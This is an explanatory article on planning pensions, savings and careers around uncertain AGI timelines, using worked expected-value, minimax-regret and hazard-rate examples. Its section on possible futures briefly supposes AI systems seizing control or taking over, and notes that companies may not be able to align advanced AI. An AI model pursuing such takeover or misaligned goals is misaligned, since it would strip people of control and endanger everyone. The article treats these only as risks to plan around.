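# Planning a life around short AGI timelines, and whether communities should give standard advice

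## What it means to plan around the arrival of AGI

Some people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within years or a few decades. AGI is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Planning around its arrival means taking that expectation into account in long-term decisions, such as what to study, how much to save, where to live, and whether to have children. People have to make these decisions without knowing when AGI will arrive.

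Suppose a 30-year-old starts a new job in December 2026 and must decide by the end of the month whether to pay part of her salary into a pension she cannot touch until she is 60. She thinks AGI may come within ten years. If it does, the pension could be useless, because she is dead or because goods have become so cheap that nobody needs savings. It could also be her only income, if machines have replaced her at work and she owns nothing else. If AGI does not come, she will need a pension at 60 for the same reasons people that age need one now.

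### What would have to arrive

AGI is defined by its abilities, whereas transformative AI is any AI, whatever its design, that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence usually means AI that does nearly everything better than any person. Many forecasters expect superintelligence soon after AGI because, as the blogger Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), AI that can take over AI research can quickly build its own successors.

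Whether to pay into a pension depends mostly on when AI transforms the economy. A company could run AGI in a data centre for some time while wages, rents and pensions continue much as before. How long the transformation would take after AGI arrives is one of the main disagreements among forecasters.

"AGI" is also too vague a term for scoring forecasts. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Lee points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that this leaves open how anyone would grade the prediction a year later. More careful groups use narrower milestones. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for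 software. The same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two higher milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a somewhat higher bar than AGI.

### Why a timeline is not a date

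A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI arrives: some chance for 2027, some for 2028 and so on, with some left over for "never". People tend to quote a single year from it, often the median, the point by which they think arrival is as likely as not. That throws away most of what a planner needs. Here is a timeline for the 30-year-old, with invented numbers:

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total | Her age |
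|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% | 31 |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% | 32 |
| 2029 | 12% | 34% | 33 |
| 2030 | 9% | 43% | 34 |
| 2031 | 7% | 50% | 35 |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 70% | 36–40 |
| 2037–2056 | 15% | 85% | 41–60 |
| after 2056, or never | 15% | 100% | over 60 |

If a friend asks her for a date, she can honestly say 2028, the most likely single year, or 2031, the median. Neither date is much use for planning her pension, and someone who heard only "2028" would misjudge the chances that AGI comes later. By her own estimates, there is a 78% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2028, a 30% chance that it won't have arrived by the time she turns 40, and a 15% chance that it won't have arrived by the time she reaches pension age.

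This confusion happens in practice. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, a primer from a careers-advice charity, gives a reason for the long tail in the table. AI progress has depended on fast growth in computing power and research effort, and sustaining that growth takes an ever larger share of the economy and the research workforce. The primer predicts bottlenecks around 2028 to 2032, so either AGI arrives before them or progress slows a lot. On that argument, the next few years carry an unusually large share of the probability, and the rest is spread thinly over decades.

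### Where forecasts stand in December 2026

AI systems can now often complete very large software engineering (SWE) projects if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, recently estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. AI systems do worse at open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in a test by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), described in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

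METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. On 10 November they announced that all of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Previously, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of the AI researcher arriving before 2029.

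The group's methods give different dates. An extrapolation from researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's main model, when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of that model gave a probability of under 4% for such a speed-up by November. A miss that large is a good reason to move toward earlier dates, but also to treat the new dates as tentative, since some of them come from the same model with the runs that didn't match removed.

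The forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause. Someone deciding about a pension needs a forecast that includes the chance of a pause. The more likely she thinks a pause is, the later that forecast will be than the published one.

Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines, though not always by as much. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Their view is partly understandable, because most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months, as Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped.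 Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Some forecasts are still much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the forecasts of a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Lee gives the panel's median for AGI as 2050. Definitions cannot explain much of the gap, because the panel's bar is, if anything, lower than the AI Futures Project's top rung. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms top-tenth experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Timing explains some of the gap, since the panel answered in April and May, months before METR's estimate, but the rest looks like real disagreement.

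Kapoor and two colleagues published the main opposing view on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but the drugs must still go through clinical trials that take years. They do not treat this delay as fixed, and would like to make the trials faster. Two of the three had set out the background in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything over decades.

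The two camps are partly arguing about different events. AI could take over AI research in 2027 and pension funds could still be operating in 2040. But the camps do disagree about whether AI can soon do open-ended research unaided, which the early dates depend on. The rejected papers are evidence against this and the doubled pace at Anthropic is evidence for it, although AI could speed up research a good deal just by doing the easily checked parts very fast.

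### Two reasons for asking

Two people with identical timelines can need quite different advice because their aims differ. Someone may want her own life, and her family's, to go well (the personal aim), or want to influence how AI turns out for everyone (the altruistic aim). Plenty of people have both aims.

The aims differ most in how they treat disaster. If AI kills everyone, no pension balance helps, so a saver can almost ignore that possibility when she works out how much she will need at 60. Someone with the altruistic aim may think about little else, because she hopes to make that outcome less likely. 80,000 Hours, which writes for people with the altruistic aim, counts only a few thousand people working full time on the risks and suggests that anyone undecided try joining them for five years. That could be excellent advice for someone who wants influence and still be of little use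 to someone worried about paying rent at 70.

The saver and the altruist also have different deadlines. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until some AI system has a given ability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The saver cares mostly about effects on the physical world, particularly on wages and prices. The point of no return matters more to the altruist, and it might pass before consumers notice any change. Slow-moving institutions would give the saver more time, but they would give the altruist more time only if AI systems, or a few people in charge of them, could not seize control before adoption had spread.

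Most of the written advice on planning around AGI comes from two overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a movement, begun around Oxford in about 2009, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then try to do it. 80,000 Hours grew out of it. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and its members care about reasoning well under uncertainty, including estimating probabilities, correcting for biases and making bets. Both communities took advanced AI seriously early on, and people in both often post their life decisions online for others to critique. A call for standard advice to people with short timelines, meaning those who put much of their probability for AGI's arrival within about ten years, appeared as early as 2021. Because of its origins,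 the advice leans toward the altruistic aim, and readers with the personal aim have to adapt it.

### Four kinds of future

Whether to save for a pension depends on what kind of world follows AGI, as well as when AGI arrives. Four kinds of world come up often in decisions like this.

Catastrophe includes human extinction, a permanent loss of control to AI systems, and a war or engineered pandemic bad enough to end ordinary life. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself considers a loss of control during 2027 realistic but unlikely.

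In a future of shared abundance, AI does most of the work, output rises many times over, and the gains reach nearly everybody through taxes, public services or very cheap goods. 80,000 Hours reasons that if world output grew a hundredfold, spending on welfare and international aid would grow about as much. That follows only if governments keep spending the same share of output on them, and they might not, particularly if they no longer need most people as workers or soldiers.

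If only a few hold the abundance, the machines and perhaps the output are the same as in a world of widely shared abundance, but a small group of companies, states or individuals keeps the proceeds. The 80,000 Hours primer ranks concentration of power second among the biggest and most neglected problems, after loss of control. A person who lives on her wages could end up poorer than she is today even though the world is far richer, and her standard of living might depend on what she already owns when wages fall.

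An ordinary future is one in which AI has not upended work, money and institutions by the date a person is planning for. This could happen because governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, because adoption is slow, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, or because the technology stalls. In the "Plateau" scenario of CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of stories for policymakers, AI stalls and settles into useful but narrow applications. The scenario describes models that still fail at basic reasoning in 2026, which already looks outdated, but progress could still stall later, at a higher level of capability.

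One kind of future can turn into another, so 2031 could be ordinary even if 2056 is not. The 30-year-old might have several more years of normal work, then a decade in which shareholders do very well but employees don't, then shared abundance by the time she is 60. She would then never need the pension, but she would have needed money for most of the thirty years before she turned 60.

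## Turning an uncertain forecast into a decision

The 30-year-old has a timeline and a list of possible futures, and now has to decide whether to pay into a pension. She can do this by calculating the expected value of paying in, which is the average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

### The calculation

1. List the futures that could bear on the choice.
2. Give each one a probability, so that they add up to 100%.
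3. Estimate how much better or worse off the choice would leave her in each future, compared with not making it.
4. Multiply each of those differences by the probability of its future.
5. Add up the results. A total above zero favours the choice.

A decision should rest on an estimate of how much difference the choice makes, which is easy to confuse with how good or bad the future will be. So extinction, however likely, adds nothing to the case for the pension.

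The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that paying in lowers her wellbeing by 1 unit in every future, because she has less to spend now. Suppose also that it adds 10 units if the future is still ordinary when she is 60, and nothing otherwise. Her timeline implies a 15% chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. She adds 5 percentage points for the possibility that it arrives but pensions and wages carry on much as before, and divides the other 80% among the remaining futures.

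| Future when she is 60 | Chance | Benefit minus cost | Chance × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 10 − 1 = +9 | +1.80 |
| Catastrophe | 25% | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.25 |
| Shared abundance | 30% | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.30 |
| Abundance held by a few | 25% | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.25 |
| Total | 100% | | +1.00 |

Because the cost is the same in every case, she can get the same answer faster by subtracting it once from the expected benefit: 0.2 × 10 − 1 = +1. She should pay in, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance the money will do her no good.

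Paying in is worth it if she thinks the chance of an ordinary future is above the break-even point, which is the cost divided by the benefit, here 1/10, or 10%. With these payoffs, she doesn't need to decide whether AI is more likely to kill people or to make them rich, because shifting probability from one to the other doesn't change the expected value of paying in.

The benefit of 10 is as much a guess as the 20%, though people tend to argue about it less. If she expects to inherit a house, for example, the pension might bring her only 4 units. The break-even chance would then rise to 25% and she should keep her money, while someone with the same timeline who needs the pension more could be right to make the opposite choice.

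If the 30-year-old planned around a single date, treating her median of 2031 as the year AGI arrives and changes everything, she would give the pension no chance of being useful. Trevor Levin gives a less extreme example in the newsletter Multiplier. A student is considering a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027 and would make each later year of work 40% more effective until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because seven years of work without the degree achieve as much as five years at 1.4 times the effect. When Levin spreads the arrival over a range of dates, taking the degree is slightly better, though it is worse once he also allows for leverage, meaning how much one person's effort changes the outcome in each scenario. A calculation from the median can therefore hide a real difference between two options.

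### If she doesn't trust her probabilities

Even if she made up the 20% figure, she often only needs to know which side of the break-even chance she is on. If any figure between 12% and 50% seems reasonable to her, she should pay in, and she doesn't need to settle on an exact number. The decision is harder if her range runs from 3% to 30%, because that range includes the break-even chance.

Her uncertainty doesn't justify planning for whichever future suits her. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't erupt because the experts find that credible too. Someone who empties her savings because experts find AGI in 2027 credible makes the same mistake.

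Minimax regret, a decision rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, doesn't require probabilities. For each option, the person deciding works out her regret in each possible future, which is the gap between what she would get and the most any option would have given her in that future. She then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret in an ordinary future | Regret in any other future | Largest regret |
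|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Don't pay in | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If she pays in and the future isn't ordinary, she wastes 1 unit. If she doesn't pay in and the future is ordinary, she misses out on a net gain of 9 units. Minimax regret therefore favours paying in.

The rule gives the same answer as the expected-value calculation here, but it would still favor paying in if an ordinary future had only a 1% chance, when the expected value of paying in is 0.01 × 10 − 1 = −0.9. Because the rule uses no probabilities, it can't account for what she does know about how likely each future is.

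The rule's recommendation can also change when she considers an option she won't take, even if she learns nothing new about pensions or AI. Suppose she adds a year of expensive travel, worth +12 if no ordinary future follows and −5 if one does. The best result outside an ordinary future is now 12, so the largest regrets become 13 for paying in, 12 for not paying in and 14 for travelling. Not paying in now has the smallest of these, so the recommendation switches to that.

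*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact as a common mistake. That seems right for people with the altruistic aim. Thousands of them are making such choices and they care about the combined result, so some can risk achieving nothing if the average is better. The 30-year-old has a better reason to worry about the worst case because she has only one old age, though she could also account for it by counting poverty at 60 as a suitably large loss in the expected-value table.

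Minimax regret is most useful for showing how lopsided the stakes are. Here, wrongly staying out would cost her nine times as much as wrongly paying in. Whether that justifies paying in still depends on the forecast, so she can check how far her estimate is from the break-even chance.

### From a median to a yearly chance

Forecasters often publish only a median, but a planner doing a calculation like this one needs the chance that AGI will have arrived by some other date. The quickest way to get that is to assume a constant hazard rate, which means that AGI has the same chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived before.

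With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). That chance is one half at the median, *m* years away, so e^(−*hm*) = 1/2 and *h* = ln 2 / *m*, or about 0.693 / *m*. A median five years away gives a hazard rate of 13.9% a year, and a median twenty years away gives 3.5%.

Strictly, these are continuous rates, like interest that compounds at every instant. The chance over a whole year is slightly lower, at 12.9% and 3.4%, but the difference is tiny compared with anyone's uncertainty about the median.

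If the median forecast for AGI is *m* years away, the chance of no AGI halves every *m* years. With a twenty-year median, there is a 50% chance of no AGI after twenty years and a 35% chance after thirty. With a five-year median, the chance is 25% after ten years and 1.6% after thirty.

With that last figure, paying into the pension isn't worthwhile. The 30-year-old's own timeline has the same five-year median, at the end of 2031, but leaves a 15% chance of no AGI after thirty years. Excluding the 5 points she added for slow adoption, paying in has an expected value of +0.5 on her timeline and −0.84 with the constant hazard, so the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions.

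Working out the hazard from her timeline shows where they part:

| Period | Chance AGI arrives then | Chance it hasn't arrived before | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 100% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 92% | 15% |
| 2029 | 12% | 78% | 15% |
| 2030 | 9% | 66% | 14% |
| 2031 | 7% | 57% | 12% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 50% | about 10% |
| 2037–2056 | 15% | 30% | about 3% |

Her hazard rises for a couple of years and then falls. Forecasters' timelines tend to have this shape. Ord reports the March 2026 forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave it a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. That is a hazard of roughly 11% a year for the rest of this term, 15% a year in the next and 10% a year in the third.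 His group has since moved its dates earlier, but we would expect a rise and then a fall from any forecaster who thinks the current growth in computing power can't last.

The hazard would fall even without such a bottleneck, because each year without AGI is evidence that AGI is hard to build. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy, with a 25% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 2% chance. The combined chance for the first year is 13.5%. After ten years without AGI, the probability of the easy case falls to about 6%, and the combined yearly chance falls to about 3.5%. Someone who assumes a constant hazard doesn't update on this evidence. If they started with a five-year median, they would reach 2036 without AGI and still expect it in about five years.

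Assuming a constant hazard rate is fine for a two-year lease or a five-year loan, but bad for a thirty-year pension. Anyone planning that far ahead should look for the forecaster's full distribution or, if there isn't one, write down their own estimate with a long tail.

Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a very long tail. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. In July he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he couldn't rule out its arriving within nine months (Wiblin, 2026). With a forecast this wide, nearly every long-term plan could turn out to be useless or badly needed.

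### Where personal choices make a difference

In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), Jeff Kaufman wrote that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He plans for this in his work on detecting new pathogens, because AI makes dangerous pathogens easier to design, so a detection system has to be ready sooner. But he had mostly ignored it in his personal life. He looked at historical returns and utility prices when he decided to get more solar panels but not a heat pump. He was also saving for retirement, booking dance gigs a year or more ahead, and raising his children for a world essentially like that of the recent past.

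He admits that this looks inconsistent but defends it. He thinks most futures with extremely capable AI would be either very good or very bad, and if everyone ends up rich or dead, it won't matter much how wisely he saved, spent or brought up his children. His personal decisions matter most if AI turns out to be "perhaps only as transformative as the internet has been". So he plans his private life for that case, even if it isn't the most likely one. His job is different because his work might affect how the extreme futures turn out.

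This argument uses the expected-value table again, with the benefit set to zero in every row except the ordinary future. The zeros for catastrophe are hard to dispute. But "rich or dead" leaves out the future in which a few people hold the wealth, where the benefit is much less obviously zero.

Femi (2025), in *Thoughts on the Eve of AGI*, reasons the same way as Kaufman but plans for a different future. Femi chooses not to think much about a singleton (a single actor that controls everything), "however likely it may be". Femi plans instead for massive wealth inequality, "a world where my choices may matter". In that world AI has made human labour worthless, but anyone with capital can invest it in AI labour and earn more.

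If the 30-year-old agrees with Femi, she might assign a benefit of 5 units to the future in which a few hold the abundance. At a 25% chance, that adds 1.25 and raises the expected value of paying in from +1 to +2.25. The expected value would still be +0.25 if she gave an ordinary future no chance, so even someone who is certain that AI will have upended everything by 2056 can have a reason to save.

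Whether 5 is a sensible number is disputed. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that abundance will still be finite, so there must be some way to divide it, and money could well be part of that. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* argues that as goods become abundant, time becomes the main constraint, as it already is for billionaires, and the sum an average person needs eventually falls. The same post predicts that people who can no longer sell their labour won't be able to buy scarce things such as Malibu mansions, so whoever owns them at the transition would keep them, though it also predicts political pressure against that outcome. Savings could therefore matter a great deal for buying things that stay scarce and hardly at all for buying things that become abundant, such as food. For a woman worried about rent at 70, much depends on whether modest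 flats stay scarce.

A commenter replying to *Personal AI Planning* on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further, suggesting that a person's money, health and power at some crucial moment could matter more than they ever have. A person might need to still be alive when treatments that greatly extend life become available, and be able to afford them. There might later be a scramble for resources, perhaps even an auction of solar systems, though the commenter calls this example probably quite silly. If money, health and power at such a moment decide whether someone lives for a million years, even a small chance of that could outweigh everything else in the table.

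The commenter then admits to not living this way, partly because she thinks progress will probably stall first, and isn't sure that this is rational. It may be. A huge prize should affect a choice only to the extent that the choice changes her chance of winning it. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 units, and a year's pension payments cost her 1 unit and raise her chance of winning by one in ten thousand. The payments then add 0.1 units of expected value, a tenth of their cost. Nobody knows the real figures, and a number that small and uncertain shouldn't determine a life plan. The argument is stronger for health than for money, because she has to be alive to win any of these prizes, and staying alive is worthwhile in an ordinary future too.

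Kaufman and his critics mostly agree on saving, though for different reasons, but they disagree about what form the savings should take. Solar panels are a good investment if life goes on as before, whereas someone who wants to be well placed during a transition would rather have money she can move.

### Choices that would be bearable in an ordinary future

The best-known advice of this kind is Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). Mowshowitz thought at the time that AGI, if it came reasonably soon, was very likely to wipe out everything of value. He still argued that "Normal Life is Worth Living", and told readers to save for retirement, have children if they wanted them, and avoid running up debts they never meant to repay, with an exception for mortgages.

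Part of his case, as in the table, is that an ordinary future could still happen. He cites employees at RAND, the US think tank that planned for nuclear war, who famously didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to use them. Given the close calls of the Cold War, he doesn't think they were crazy. But he thinks a small yearly risk of annihilation shouldn't radically change how people live unless their actions affect that risk.

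He also argues that giving up security in an ordinary future for a better life now, in case the world ends early, is a poor trade because there aren't many good ways to make it. The first few treats are worth having, and he supports doing the most important things on a bucket list early, but the returns drop quickly after that. Living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day or a month, he says, but not for years.

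Debt shows why it is hard to act on an uncertain forecast. Someone who takes out a loan due in 2033 must decide what she will do if the world is still there in 2033. If she plans to repay, she must start preparing now, so the loan gives her little extra to spend. If she doesn't plan to repay, she is betting her finances on when the predicted event will happen, as well as whether it will.

Mowshowitz thinks people who are unprepared for an ordinary future already suffer for it. They feel stressed, worry those who love them, seem less reliable to colleagues, and find it harder to admit a mistake once they have more to lose by admitting it. If so, saving would have a larger benefit in every row of the table, including catastrophe, because she would have peace of mind in the meantime. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* adds that living as though there were plenty of time protects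 against impulsive choices, such as spending one later regrets, though it acknowledges that this is partly a matter of taste.

These claims about psychology rest on Mowshowitz's own observation and experience, and he concedes that people differ. His argument about timing is also weaker now. In 2023, the most extreme forecasts he had seen put a high probability on doom within a decade, which he judged long enough for people to suffer the consequences of living recklessly. Some forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. Someone who was sure that the world would end a year after that could spend freely and expect never to repay the debt.

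Hardly anyone has good reason to be that sure. The forecasts for 2027 are about what AI will be able to do, and a person can accept them and still expect to be alive and paying rent in 2035. Shorter timelines do justify more of the marginal shifts that Mowshowitz already recommended. The 30-year-old might take the big trip next summer instead of at 45, provided she could easily absorb the cost if 2045 turned out to be an ordinary year.

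### Reversible choices and the value of waiting

Kaufman came to suspect that his solar panels were a mistake even if they earned a good return, because if he had kept the money invested, he could have moved it as AI developed. He adds that he might prefer to rent if he didn't already own a home.

A choice is reversible if she can easily undo it later. Renting a flat is fairly reversible, and having a child is not. Many choices are in between, and some are easier to undo than they look. Mowshowitz points out that a saver in the United States can empty a retirement account early by paying a 10% penalty plus tax. The 30-year-old, however, can't touch her pension until she is 60.

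If a choice is hard to undo and she expects to learn something useful soon, waiting has a value of its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she could make one large pension payment now or in two years. Paying now has an expected value of +1, as before. By the end of 2028, she expects her estimate of the chance of an ordinary future to have either risen to 36% or fallen to 4%, with equal probability. (These must average to her current estimate of 20%, or she should change that estimate today.) Waiting would lose her some growth, reducing the benefit in an ordinary future from 10 units to 9.

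If her estimate rises to 36%, she pays in, with an expected value of 0.36 × 9 − 1 = +2.24. If it falls to 4%, she keeps the money and gets 0. The average is +1.12, so waiting is slightly better than paying now. If the delay cut the benefit to 8 units, the average would be +0.94, and she should pay at once. Waiting is worthwhile only if the news could change her decision and the delay reduces the benefit only a little.

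Ord thinks the uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, when it will be too late for anything but knee-jerk responses. He is probably right about preparing the world for transformative AI, which is his subject. But a saver only needs to know whether the chance of an ordinary future has dropped below her break-even of 10%, not when AGI will arrive, and she might well learn that from two more years of watching AI and the job market.

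She can also seek out new evidence. A comment on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI timelines* points out that the plan a person follows affects how good her later estimates will be. A year in a job where she sees what AI can and can't do would teach her more than a year of reading forecasts. Someone already certain of a date would see no value in that, so false certainty would also lead her to miss a chance to learn.

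It is often best to split a big irreversible choice into smaller ones. If a pension scheme lets members stop contributing, someone who joins commits only the money she has already paid in, rather than thirty years of contributions. She can sign up now and reconsider every year. Quitting a career to live on savings is harder to divide into steps, though a sabbatical or a shorter working week may come close.

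Making a plan requires giving up even less. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* suggests writing down now what one would do if very powerful AI arrived, then leaving the plan in a drawer until there is reason to act. The newsletter calls it a terrible idea to change everything in response to an uncertain prediction, and warns against cashing out all one's savings. The 30-year-old's plan could be a single page stating how low the chance of an ordinary future would have to be for her to stop paying in, what events would lower her estimate that far, and where the money would go instead.

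## Choosing work and training

The 30-year-old already has a job, and her pension payments come out of her salary. Her 22-year-old brother is about to finish a computer science degree and hasn't chosen a job yet. He has the altruistic aim and wants to help make advanced AI safe. He could take a junior post now, or spend five years on a doctorate that would make him much better at the work. The doctorate would build career capital, meaning skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more effective, but AGI might arrive before he can use any of it.

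### What five years of training is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would produce one unit of useful work a year without the doctorate, nothing during the five years he studies, and three units a year afterwards. If his work can still affect the outcome for *T* years from today, he produces *T* units by starting work now and 3 × (*T* − 5) units by training first. Training first produces more when *T* is more than 7.5.

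A person's useful years may continue after AGI arrives. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026, 80,000 Hours' co-founder Benjamin Todd advises people to plan for the years in which they can have the most impact. For someone working on AI, those are probably the years just before and after AGI, and if the transition is slow, useful work could continue for another 10 or 15 years. For someone with the personal aim, the useful years are those in which somebody will pay for their work.

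The brother puts a 35% chance on 3 useful years, 35% on 10 and 30% on 25.

| Plan | 3 useful years (35%) | 10 useful years (35%) | 25 useful years (30%) | Expected units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work now | 3 | 10 | 25 | 12.05 |
| Train, then work | 0 | 15 | 60 | 23.25 |
| Work for three years, then train | 3 | 9 | 54 | 20.40 |

Training first gives nearly twice as much on average as working now, even though it gives nothing in about a third of cases. If he changed only the probabilities, he would have to raise the chance of the three-year scenario to about 86% for working now to give more, keeping the ratio between the other two the same.

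A first-year university student does a similar calculation in *planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, and finds that sprinting into AI safety beats slow investment only for someone at least about 91% confident in short timelines. The student acknowledges that the numbers are made up, and the threshold is this high almost entirely because of one of them, the assumption that slow investment achieves 25 times as much as sprinting if timelines are medium. If it achieved only three times as much, the threshold would fall to 44%.

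The brother could also keep his probabilities and decide that work in the three-year scenario counts for more, perhaps because fewer people are doing it. It would have to count about 12 times as much before working now beat training first. (At 12 times, working now is worth 0.35 × 3 × 12 = 12.6 units in that scenario and 11 in the other two, for a total of 23.6.)

A multiplier of 12 is high, but the comparison slightly understates the case for working now because it assumes he never trains. If he works for three years and then finds that the world hasn't changed much, he can still start the doctorate at 25. That plan, shown in the last row of the table, beats training first once short-scenario work counts about 4 times as much. The threshold also falls to about 4 if he never does a doctorate but five years in a job would double his output anyway. But many doctoral students do useful research.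 If he produced half a unit a year while studying, short-scenario work would have to count about 26 times as much for working now, with no later training, to be better.

More generally, training that takes *s* years and multiplies later output by *r* increases total output if more than *s* × *r* / (*r* − 1) useful years remain when it starts.

| Length of training | Output afterwards | Useful years needed |
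|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 6 |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 4.3 |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 7 |
| 5 years | 3 times | 7.5 |

The two-year course is Levin's master's degree. The doctorate takes more than twice as long but breaks even only half a year later, because it raises output so much more. The length of a course is therefore a poor guide to whether there is time for it. It is harder to judge whether a doctorate really triples anyone's output.

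The 80,000 Hours primer recommends planning over the next 4 to 15 years, and says that a year spent becoming 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. That is true except at the very bottom of that range. In The Cognitive Revolution, Todd says that a year of training that adds 20% makes up for the lost time in four or five years, and is therefore worthwhile even for someone with a five-year horizon. This is slightly too generous, because that person would do four years of work at 1.2 times their original rate, which equals 4.8 years of work at the original rate, instead of the 5 they would have done without the training.

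### Does work count for more if AGI comes soon?

Toby Ord thinks people who work on AI risk are probably neglecting slow projects. His example in *Broad Timelines* is writing a book, which needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the publisher's delays and a year or more for readers to find it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected from it. A project several times better than the alternatives would still be much better than them after a 20% discount.

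He also acknowledges that AI safety may be more neglected now than later, which favours quick work and sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. Overall, he guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time after they consider them.

His examples come from his own career. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which asks people to give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he now considers it one of the best things he has done. These examples show that slow projects can do a lot of good, but both succeeded. Someone choosing a project today has to estimate the average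 result, including the organisations that never grow and the books that hardly anyone reads.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that most people should focus on short timelines, or at least most of the talent should. He put a 25% chance on AI fully automating AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. On those odds a five-year book would keep roughly half its value rather than 80%, which is a real difference but not a decisive one. His other arguments carry more of the weight:

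- Short timelines give each person more leverage. Few people are working on them, they are riskier, and it is easier to design an approach for a world that still looks like today's.
- Planning for the near future is also better for people's thinking, because they reason more concretely about it.
- Work aimed at short timelines remains useful if AGI comes later, whereas work aimed at long timelines transfers less well in the other direction.

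The table counts a year of the brother's work now as one unit however long he turns out to have, which may overstate how much of its value would carry over to a longer timeline. A method for catching a misbehaving model could still be useful in 2035 if models haven't changed too much, but knowing which official to call in 2027 probably won't be. Ord points out that by 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different balance between the United States and China, and a public with much stronger feelings about AI. Such changes would make knowledge of how things work today less valuable, whether someone gained it in a job or on a course.

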